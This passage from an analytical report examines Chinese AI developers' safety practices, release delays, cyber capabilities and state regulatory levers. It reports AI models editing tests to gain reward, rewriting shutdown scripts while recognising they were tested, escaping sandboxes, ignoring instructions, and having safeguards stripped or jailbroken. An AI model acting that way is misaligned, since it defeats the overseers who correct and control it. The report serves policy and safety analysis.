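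DeepSeek's private evaluation in 2025 fits the framework quite well, since it covered self-replication, a risk TC260 had named a year earlier. Chow reported the evaluation in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, published the same month as version 2.0 of the framework, and noted that Beijing was trying to make China's AI industry more aware of such risks. The framework may have prompted the tests, but foreign developers and researchers were also testing for self-replication, so DeepSeek could equally have taken the idea from them.

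The company's best-documented technical work concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent that gets a point each time its program passes a set of checks can write a better program, or it can edit the checks so that anything passes. If editing the checks earns the same point, training will reinforce it, and the model may learn that tampering with oversight is rewarded. This is close to the third example in TC260's box, where models broke out of isolation to improve their scores.

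DeepSeek had faced the problem long before version 3.0. When it trained R1, it scored reasoning tasks by fixed rules, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. It avoided using another neural network to score them, because R1 could have learned to get high scores without solving the problem. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in agents, where it is harder to detect because one task can involve hundreds of steps.

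This is real safety work, and it changes how the model behaves instead of adding a filter that people who download the model can leave out. But it isn't good evidence of official influence, because DeepSeek started before Beijing said much about the subject and has an obvious commercial reason to continue. Customers don't want a coding agent that doctors tests to hide broken software. A company that followed only its commercial interest would fix that problem but neglect resistance to shutdown, which rarely bothers paying customers.

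V4-Pro's results are consistent with this. Concordia AI found that the model often rewrote shutdown scripts, the behaviour in TC260's first example, and often recognised that it was being tested. This recognition makes the result hard to interpret. The model might have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle and would obey a real one, or it might behave worse outside tests. DeepSeek hasn't publicly described any change in training to make its models accept shutdown.

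Evidence on isolation comes from two other developers. MiniMax strengthened its defences after M4 escaped from its sandbox, which contains the model but does not make it less inclined to escape. Outsiders discovered the problem with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot had been due to publish K3's weights in late July, so a fix to its own service could not have reached every copy. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argued that China and the United States should set up direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Such a channel would be most useful before a model's weights are public.

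There is less evidence of work on loss of control at the larger groups. CAICT thanked Alibaba and Tencent for help with its January report, which recommends hiding from a model whether it is being tested, setting traps to reveal concealed abilities, and monitoring its reasoning for signs of deception. So someone at each company probably knows about these methods. CAICT also recorded that 18 companies disclosed their practices under the alliance pledge in July 2025, including on frontier safety research. Such a disclosure may simply describe a research project, and it doesn't show that a company tested its flagship model for loss of control.

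The provision on human intervention fits Chinese developers' business least well. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that people can remove the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers can't update every copy. Zhipu's 12-hour withdrawal plan therefore covers only its own app and API. A logistics company that runs an agent on downloaded GLM weights needs its own monitoring and a shutdown script that the agent can't edit.

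## Delayed weights and restricted capabilities

Publishing the weights is the most important safety decision for companies that give their models away, because they can't withdraw the weights or enforce their filters on other people's copies.

Refusal training comes with the weights, but removing it is cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), an account of tests by Anthropic, put the cost for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, which a criminal group can afford.

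Withholding weights can also give defenders a head start, which lasts until someone publishes a comparable model. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and offered it only to trusted security teams. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

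But keeping weights private also hurts defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's earlier model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the guardrails on leading US models stopped them from helping. A company could meet part of this need by giving known defenders special access to a hosted model.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

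Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and Zhipu wanted to strengthen its protections first. Zhipu wrote in the model card that these skills had developed faster than it expected.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find software flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. The score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits, rose more, from 24.4 to 54.4. Writing exploits is the more dangerous skill, and the best closed models were still ahead at it.

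Zhipu also worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies to test the model on real software. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). More than 1,000 were medium to high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS.

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that only trusted partners could use GLM-5.3 at first. Zhipu also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get only the training. Axios reported that Zhipu acknowledged it would lose control over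 how people used the model once the weights were public.

IT之家 reported that the weights came out on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. This matches the extra evaluation period Zhipu described, although KIberblick wrote that Zhipu had let an announced date pass. Sources also disagree about the licence, though criminals would ignore its terms either way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls it an MIT licence, which would allow almost any use. IT之家 describes a custom licence, and its account is more reliable because it came from a Zhipu manager.

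It is much less clear what changed during the two weeks. Zhipu does not appear to have published a before-and-after comparison of the safeguards, and later tests suggest they were still weak. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, but that comparison favours a company that can keep filters on its servers.

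GLM-5.3 also retained its hacking ability. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Vonk. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and used them together in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

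Testers with less of a stake also found the model strong at cyberattacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured its ability to develop attack code at more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. That problem is closer to loss of control, which Zhipu had not given as a reason for the delay.

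The two-week delay also widened the gap between open and closed models by only about a tenth, since UK AISI had estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking. To repair all 2,436 flaws in those two weeks, software makers would have had to fix about 174 a day, although the partners may have reported many of them earlier.

The delay probably cost Zhipu some sales, since ordinary customers had to wait while partners tested the model.

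### Moonshot's filtered training data

In October, Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from its exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. It kept the general coding material. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

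The filtered model scored only about a tenth lower than the other version and still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so the company could stay within this limit and still publish the best hacking model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's tiers are stricter on this point, because they require the committee's approval even for a model that only matches the strongest open-weight one.

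However, K3.1 Pro may not have added much to what criminals could already get. In July, CAISI had scored K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench, far below the figure Zhipu published for GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 weights were already public when Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro.

The effect of removing training data stays with the weights, unlike that of a separate filter. Outsiders can only partly check Moonshot's claim. They can test the published model, but to measure how much removing the data achieved, they would also need a version trained with that data.

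The measure doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot AI much. The company reported a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The customers most likely to notice the measure are those who want to search their own software for flaws, a use Moonshot promotes as a benefit of open weights. The company may also have had legal reasons for caution, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier.

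Moonshot's announced cuts covered only hacking, not the chemical and biological weapons that FAR.AI later got the model to help with.

### Alibaba and Tencent

Far less information is available about the two larger groups, Alibaba and Tencent. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, mentioned that they had "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but gave no details. Bloomberg had reported that Alibaba strengthened the safeguards on Qwen4-Max, again without a description that outsiders could test. The restrictions might be anything from a few new filters to limits covering both biological weapons and hacking.

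Keeping Qwen4-Max closed probably does more for safety than any of these restrictions, but safety is unlikely to be Alibaba's main reason for doing so. The company had also kept Qwen3-Max closed, before the incidents that reportedly worried it.

Tencent has the expertise to examine its models, since its security laboratory, Xuanwu, was one of Zhipu's partners in testing GLM-5.3. But there is no public sign that Tencent put its own Hunyuan 4 through similar trials.

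### MiniMax's reserved capabilities

MiniMax announced the broadest restrictions. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that the company launched M4 on 3 December 2026 and said it would publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. It also reduced some hacking abilities in the public version. A separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions, which Ma described as "compliant" and "domestic".

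MiniMax's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the US standards agency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). NIST invites cryptographers to attack submitted algorithms before it chooses a standard, so the broken ones may not protect anything in use.

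Ma credited M4 with this, but CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributed it to MIM, a separate internal model that MiniMax opens only to vetted researchers. Both could be right if MIM is a specialised version of M4.

MiniMax gave up more than Zhipu had, at least in principle, because its paying customers also get a weaker model. This does not seem to have hurt the launch. According to 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*, M4 received as much applause as M3 had received criticism half a year earlier. MiniMax also advertised M4 as at the frontier of open-source models, although nobody could download it yet. That claim will pressure the company to publish the weights even if the evaluations go badly.

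Third-party evaluation could make M4 the most thoroughly checked of these releases if MiniMax names the evaluators and publishes their findings. For now, outsiders can test the weakened version through the API but cannot access the Cyber edition.

Reserving the Cyber edition for Chinese institutions is also odd if the purpose is purely protective. A flaw in Windows affects users everywhere, and the engineers who can fix it work for an American company. Chinese researchers could report the flaws they find, but foreign governments may suspect that some researchers will withhold them for use in attacks.

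The announced restrictions again concern hacking and code-breaking. MiniMax may test M4 for biological risks before publishing the weights, but it has not announced any limits on the model's abilities in biology.

### Caution and revenue

All these measures can also make money, since private weights keep rival hosts away and a warning about a model's power also advertises it.

The commercial explanation fits the timing of Moonshot's release well. The company planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights 11 days after launch. It had planned about the same gap for K3 in July, before it announced any cuts to hacking ability, so the wait was probably routine. The filtered data is better evidence of caution, because Moonshot could have collected the same revenue during those 11 days without weakening the model.

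Revenue is a weaker explanation for Zhipu's first delay, because a company that wanted to profit from a period of exclusive access would have sold GLM-5.3 to everyone, not just partners. But in November Zhipu released GLM-5.4 first to subscribers to its coding service, so a staged release now brings in money from the first day.

M4 fits both explanations. Delaying the weights sends customers to MiniMax's API, but removing abilities from the version they pay for does not obviously increase sales. The restrictions might protect the company from blame if someone used M4 in an attack, which would be a selfish reason to be careful.

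### Are release practices maturing?

A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no Chinese developer before GLM-5.3 that had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The researcher concluded that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated". Concordia later wrote its guide to open-weight models with Zhipu employees, so it is a sympathetic but well-informed observer.

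The companies' methods have improved since then. Zhipu delayed a release in August, Moonshot changed how it trained a model in October, and MiniMax promised outside evaluation in December. DeepSeek's policy, published the same day as M4, replaced such one-off decisions with a standing procedure. Liu Wei, an AI researcher in Beijing quoted by Ma, described the trend as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" rather than a retreat from open source.

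Zhipu followed a more careful procedure but still published a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. None of the Chinese companies is known to have cancelled a promised open release for safety reasons. MiniMax came closest by keeping MIM internal, but few ordinary customers would have wanted a code-breaking model.

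The focus on hacking also leaves a large gap in safeguards against chemical and biological risks. Companies have good reasons to start with hacking, because public tests make the skill easy to measure and their own systems can be victims, as MiniMax discovered when M4 attacked its infrastructure. A developer would get no such warning if its model helped someone make a biological weapon. Of these companies, only DeepSeek has published a rule requiring it to check for chemical and biological risks before releasing weights.

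## How the party-state could impose safety practice

Chinese law does not yet require developers to check a model for dangerous abilities before they publish its weights. The state could require this in many ways, from a statute to a private meeting, and it has already used most of these methods on technology companies for other purposes.

### Filing, penalties and incident reports

The filing is the CAC's strongest tool, because a company can't legally open a public chatbot without one. The CAC also punishes companies after launch. In 2026 it sanctioned ByteDance's video editor Jianying and image generator Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's stricter enforcement to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular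 sectors.

The CAC is therefore willing to penalise one of the country's largest developers over something as minor as a missing label. But no publicly known penalty concerns a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or its resistance to shutdown.

Incident reports under TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies could alert regulators to a dangerous model, but only after something had gone wrong. The guidelines call for companies that provide AI services to report significant incidents, and they sort incidents into four levels. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. AI Safety in China noted that the examples also include a model that shares hacking techniques. After an incident, a company might have to suspend its service or retrain the model.

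### Standards and laws

A standard can become compulsory in two ways. The state can issue it as a mandatory national standard, as it did with the labelling standard that took effect in September 2025. Or a regulator can make its approval depend on a standard that is formally only a recommendation, as the CAC does with the filing tests. The CAC could add a few lines to the filing standard requiring developers to test whether their models accept shutdown, but it hasn't done so.

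In early November 2026, officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Such standards could apply during training, before there is a public service to file. Reports described the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to address the possibility of AI escaping human control, but they gave no timetable. The plan does not yet require anything of developers.

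The work on standards that is further along deals with other risks. On 24 November, China's market regulator said it was working with several other countries to draft an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI. The risks it named were deepfakes and model poisoning, Xinhua reported.

China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI, in which the state promises to support research, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China found no new binding duties for developers. An agency could cite the article to justify a later rule, but that is an inference from its wording.

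China has no comprehensive AI law. Two groups of legal scholars have written model laws, and a third, at Nanjing University, has proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. None of these is a government bill.

The scholars' views still matter, partly because companies help to shape them. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the first two drafts, published an article in *Science* in 2025 with several colleagues, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models, suggested more caution with frontier models and urged Chinese developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures. Wu publicly supported this caution about a year before DeepSeek published its policy. The article is good evidence that catastrophic risk has entered the legal debate, but it has no legal force.

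### Courts and ethics committees

In 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on who is liable when AI causes harm. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2* (October 2026), a victim of generative AI that runs as software must prove both harm and the provider's fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to the user. The standard is stricter for robots.

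If an AI agent deleted a hospital's appointment records after staff told it to stop, the hospital could argue that the developer was at fault for never testing whether the agent obeys a stop command. A developer that expected such lawsuits would have a reason to run the test and keep the results. This effect is an inference, and no known judgment has applied the duty to a catastrophic risk.

Liability is also poorly suited to catastrophes. A victim can sue only after the harm, and would struggle to prove which downloaded model a criminal had used. A disaster could cost far more than the developer is worth, so the threat of damages would not fully reflect the danger.

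Ethics committees can act earlier because they review research before or during the work. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from a Georgetown University project that tracks technology, lists a Chinese draft regulation that would require ethics reviews of AI technology that could endanger people or sway public opinion. The first condition could easily cover a model that helps design a pathogen. A committee could then stop a company from training the model, which a filing cannot do.

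Organisations usually appoint their own ethics committees, which is the weakness of this approach. The state's 2023 ethics rules may have led DeepSeek to set up the committee that approves its riskier releases, but this is only an inference.

### The export control proposal

China's export catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export and others that they may export only with a licence. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology, according to a 2025 notice from the commerce and science ministries.

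The state has already used the catalogue against an AI deal. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but the state planning commission, the NDRC, decided its core technology came from China. The commission cited the catalogue, along with rules on foreign investment and data exports, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026). This is strong evidence that Beijing will overrule an AI company, though the dispute concerned ownership and data rather than dangerous abilities.

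On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported further bans on the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. Those bans look designed mainly to protect secrets.

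The commerce ministry's explanation, published by Xinhua, shows how much depends on the way a company sends a restricted technology abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs a model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Runs a model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence if the risk is fairly controllable |
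| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |

The ministry wants automatic licences issued almost immediately. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, so the new rules probably wouldn't cover them. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't name the model.

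For most open-weight developers, the proposal would therefore add little more than a form. The form could still be useful if it gave officials advance notice of a powerful release. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register certain exports in advance while the ministries finish the catalogue. The consultation closed on 15 November.

The ban on malicious-code technology could be much more restrictive, depending on how officials interpret it. Any strong coding model can write some malware if a user gets past its safeguards. The ban would end open releases of the best Chinese models if it covered every model with this ability, but would barely affect those releases if it covered only systems built to produce malware. The narrower interpretation is more likely, because the ministry described the controls as precise and limited and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

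This is the formal channel that has come closest to a demand about catastrophic risk. The ministry warned that non-state groups could use the banned technology against critical infrastructure. It said it wanted to keep AI under human control and called for international cooperation on loss of control. But the proposal would restrict where the technology goes without requiring anyone to make it safer. A developer could still sell the same hacking ability to foreigners through an API without a licence, and the proposal wouldn't affect its Chinese customers.

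Safety is also only one of the motives. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the proposed revision as the latest move to protect tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington, while the ministry called it routine. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off open models without actually doing so.

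### Private meetings and other informal pressure

The proposal followed months of private talks, starting in June 2026, between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The NDRC was also involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters and the Financial Times both reported the meetings, so they are well documented by the standards of Chinese policymaking, though participants' exact words are not public.

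The options went further than the October proposal. The US think tank FDD (2026) described simple licences for weaker models and extensive monitoring for stronger ones. Officials also considered tougher criminal penalties for distillation (training a model on another model's answers). According to the risk consultancy RANE, they discussed restricting funding for AI start-ups and treating leaks of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

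Companies may have persuaded the ministry to accept automatic licences for open-source releases, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how much the meetings covered catastrophic misuse. The reported options mostly concern keeping Chinese technology out of foreign hands. Leaders of Chinese labs said in July that the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. That is compatible with the meetings, because officials can ask companies about possible limits without ordering them to stop open-source releases.

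Other informal channels have left less evidence about safety:

- Party organisations: the Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. A branch could pass on officials' worries about a model, but there is no public evidence that one has demanded a safety test.
- State shareholders: in 2021 a fund linked to the CAC bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state-backed fund later took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both subsidiaries dealt with media content, which suggests that controlling information was the main purpose. A state-appointed director could object to a dangerous release, but none is known to have done so.
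- State contracts: government agencies and state banks could refuse to buy models that lack safety tests. This would matter most to companies that depend on such customers. A requirement about catastrophic risks remains hypothetical.
- Travel limits: the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The reported concern was that they might reveal secrets or face detention. Such limits could even hurt safety by keeping Chinese researchers away from foreign colleagues who study the same dangers.
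- AIIA campaigns: these have carried the clearest requests about safety, including red-teaming before release. However, the alliance has no known penalty for a company that signs a pledge and ignores it.

### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, published the clearest argument that Beijing is moving towards restrictions. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which developers freely publish basic models, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

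Their main evidence is a proposal that Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, made in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Chen suggested registration for general-purpose technology, and export controls with a security assessment for frontier technology. Under the proposal, developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affected national security. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining similar ideas to the public.

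Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody could publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's list addresses catastrophic misuse much more directly than the export proposal does. Taken literally, though, it would probably stop most releases of leading models, since many models can now find vulnerabilities.

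Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing has tolerated open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. They also let the government, banks and the military run models offline, where no supplier can see their data or cut them off. A senior engineer at Zhipu said that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China.

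Cheung and Wang acknowledge that tiered governance is not yet law. The October proposal only partly supports them. Its banned, restricted and free categories of technology look like three tiers, but its automatic licence for open-source releases is nearly the opposite of the security review Chen wanted for frontier models.

Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, thinks the government has not decided whether to crack down on open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that Xi's July speech called for openness as well as security and control. Chinese leaders often insist on both development and security without saying which takes priority. Webster concludes that officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they must not have considered the risks unacceptable.

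Webster considers what might lead China's leaders to restrict open-weight models. He doubts they fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the state already watches online communication closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A severe cyberattack could lead to restrictions, but China was vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers long before these models existed. A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might alarm leaders more. Even then, they could require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open weights.

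He also suggests that officials may feel they have time. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, US companies should encounter new dangers first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This reasoning is reasonable for a danger that appears suddenly and publicly, but less so if a US company keeps its most capable model private or if the danger comes from weights that a Chinese company has already published.

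Webster's inference from the past releases is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that officials assessed the models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. By then, British and American government testers had reported on the model's hacking capabilities, but no Chinese agency is known to have done the same. Officials may have accepted the risk, or no one may have been responsible for measuring it.

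Other analysts mostly disagree about timing. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might find models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* expects the commitment to openness to last "for now". Webster's view fits the evidence best, because the ministries have created a way to control releases but have proposed to allow nearly all of them.

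### What limits the state

A Chinese leader could probably stop one particular release within a day. Imposing a rule that stops only dangerous releases is much harder, because someone has to judge which ones are dangerous.

Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test frontier models usually have no power over companies, and the officials with that power lack the technical knowledge. Under the export proposal, for example, the commerce ministry might have to decide whether a model counts as malicious-code technology. It would need help from testers at an institute such as CAICT, which answers to a different ministry. The CAC and the security services might also want a say, and the agencies could disagree about whether the main danger is crime, espionage or lost exports.

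The United States has a similar gap. CAISI tests models but can't block a release, and the executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before launch. But the US government has more experience testing for the worst dangers. Its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024. China has no publicly known equivalent, although it may have a secret one.

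Beijing could fairly easily bring developers' safety practices partly into line with its diplomacy. It could give one of the institutes whose staff lead TC260's AI safety group, such as CAICT, the right to test every frontier model for two weeks before release. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a company can survive such a wait.

Economic policy, however, promotes AI adoption. At a press conference on 3 November, the NDRC promised to expand the "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy, starting with uses such as mining and disaster relief. Six days later, MIIT and five other bodies named 34 model factories, which had together developed more than 1,000 industrial AI agents. Officials who have to show that factories are adopting AI have little reason to welcome a rule that delays new AI models.

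The wider economy makes delay even harder. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that total investment in China fell in the first seven months of 2026, while investment in AI kept growing. It also found that the AI industry's profits were weak, partly because companies that give models away rely on future income. A costly testing requirement would therefore hurt a favoured industry that has little money to spare. Cheap tests for known jailbreaks or shutdown resistance would not have this problem.

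Local governments have their own interest in AI companies' success. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. Cities compete for AI companies because they bring jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and a city that has invested in a developer stands to lose money if a regulator delays the developer's main model. The provincial offices that receive filings work alongside these local governments. That could make the offices lenient, though there is no public evidence that one has approved a model it thought unsafe. The conflict of interest would be most serious if Beijing left tests for catastrophic risks to the provinces.

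## The China AI Safety and Development Association as a link to companies

Several Chinese institutions that know how to test frontier models belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and they meet foreign officials and researchers under its name. CnAISDA could therefore connect Beijing's safety diplomacy with the companies that build the models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI summit in Paris. The chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, introduced it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. Xue's own institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, described the event in *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

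The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" describes it more accurately than "association". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) also point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that safety comes before development in the English name and after it in the Chinese one. They think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

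### Members, staff and money

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two bodies under the industry ministry, MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

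Unlike the other members, CCID has had little to do with AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty industry organisations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or speak for industrial development among members more focused on safety.

When CnAISDA launched, its website named ten experts but no director, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The best known are Xue, who advises China's cabinet, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public spokesperson, although the website did not list her. The contact address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

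Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025, and AI Frontiers also reported no separate staff or funding that October. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to advise Chinese developers.

CnAISDA's official status is also unclear. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the state planning commission, the NDRC, said in July 2025 that several institutions had set it up with government support. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that it isn't formally part of the government but that he heard it was under the NDRC. If so, it has a powerful patron, since the NDRC coordinates AI policy between ministries and forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. But the NDRC also leads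 the campaign to spread AI through the economy, so it has reasons to keep CnAISDA from burdening developers.

The British and US institutes are government bodies that test models themselves. The US institute, CAISI, has voluntary agreements to evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA can block releases, so the main difference is that CnAISDA lacks testers and access to companies. Canada, France and India, like China, built their institutes as networks of existing organisations.

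### What a link would have to do

CnAISDA could link diplomacy and industry in three ways. It could pass on foreign concerns to developers. For example, if British testers found that a Chinese model had escaped from a sandbox, CnAISDA could call the developer the same day and later tell the testers what had changed. It could also tell diplomats about developers' practices, such as which tests Alibaba runs and what limits it would accept. Or it could test models itself and give both sides the results to discuss.

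A conference speech is weak evidence of any of these. Better evidence would be a developer changing a test after hearing from CnAISDA, or a diplomatic proposal that used information from a developer.

### Foreign concerns

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The English text also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten humanity's existence. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which are the part a developer could apply to a model.

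Curbing the spread of dangerous models would directly affect companies that publish weights. In an article about the launch, Fu took a position much closer to theirs. She acknowledged that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. This challenged Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who had warned that open release of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu's argument is reasonable, but it defended Chinese developers' existing practice to foreigners instead of raising a foreign concern in China.

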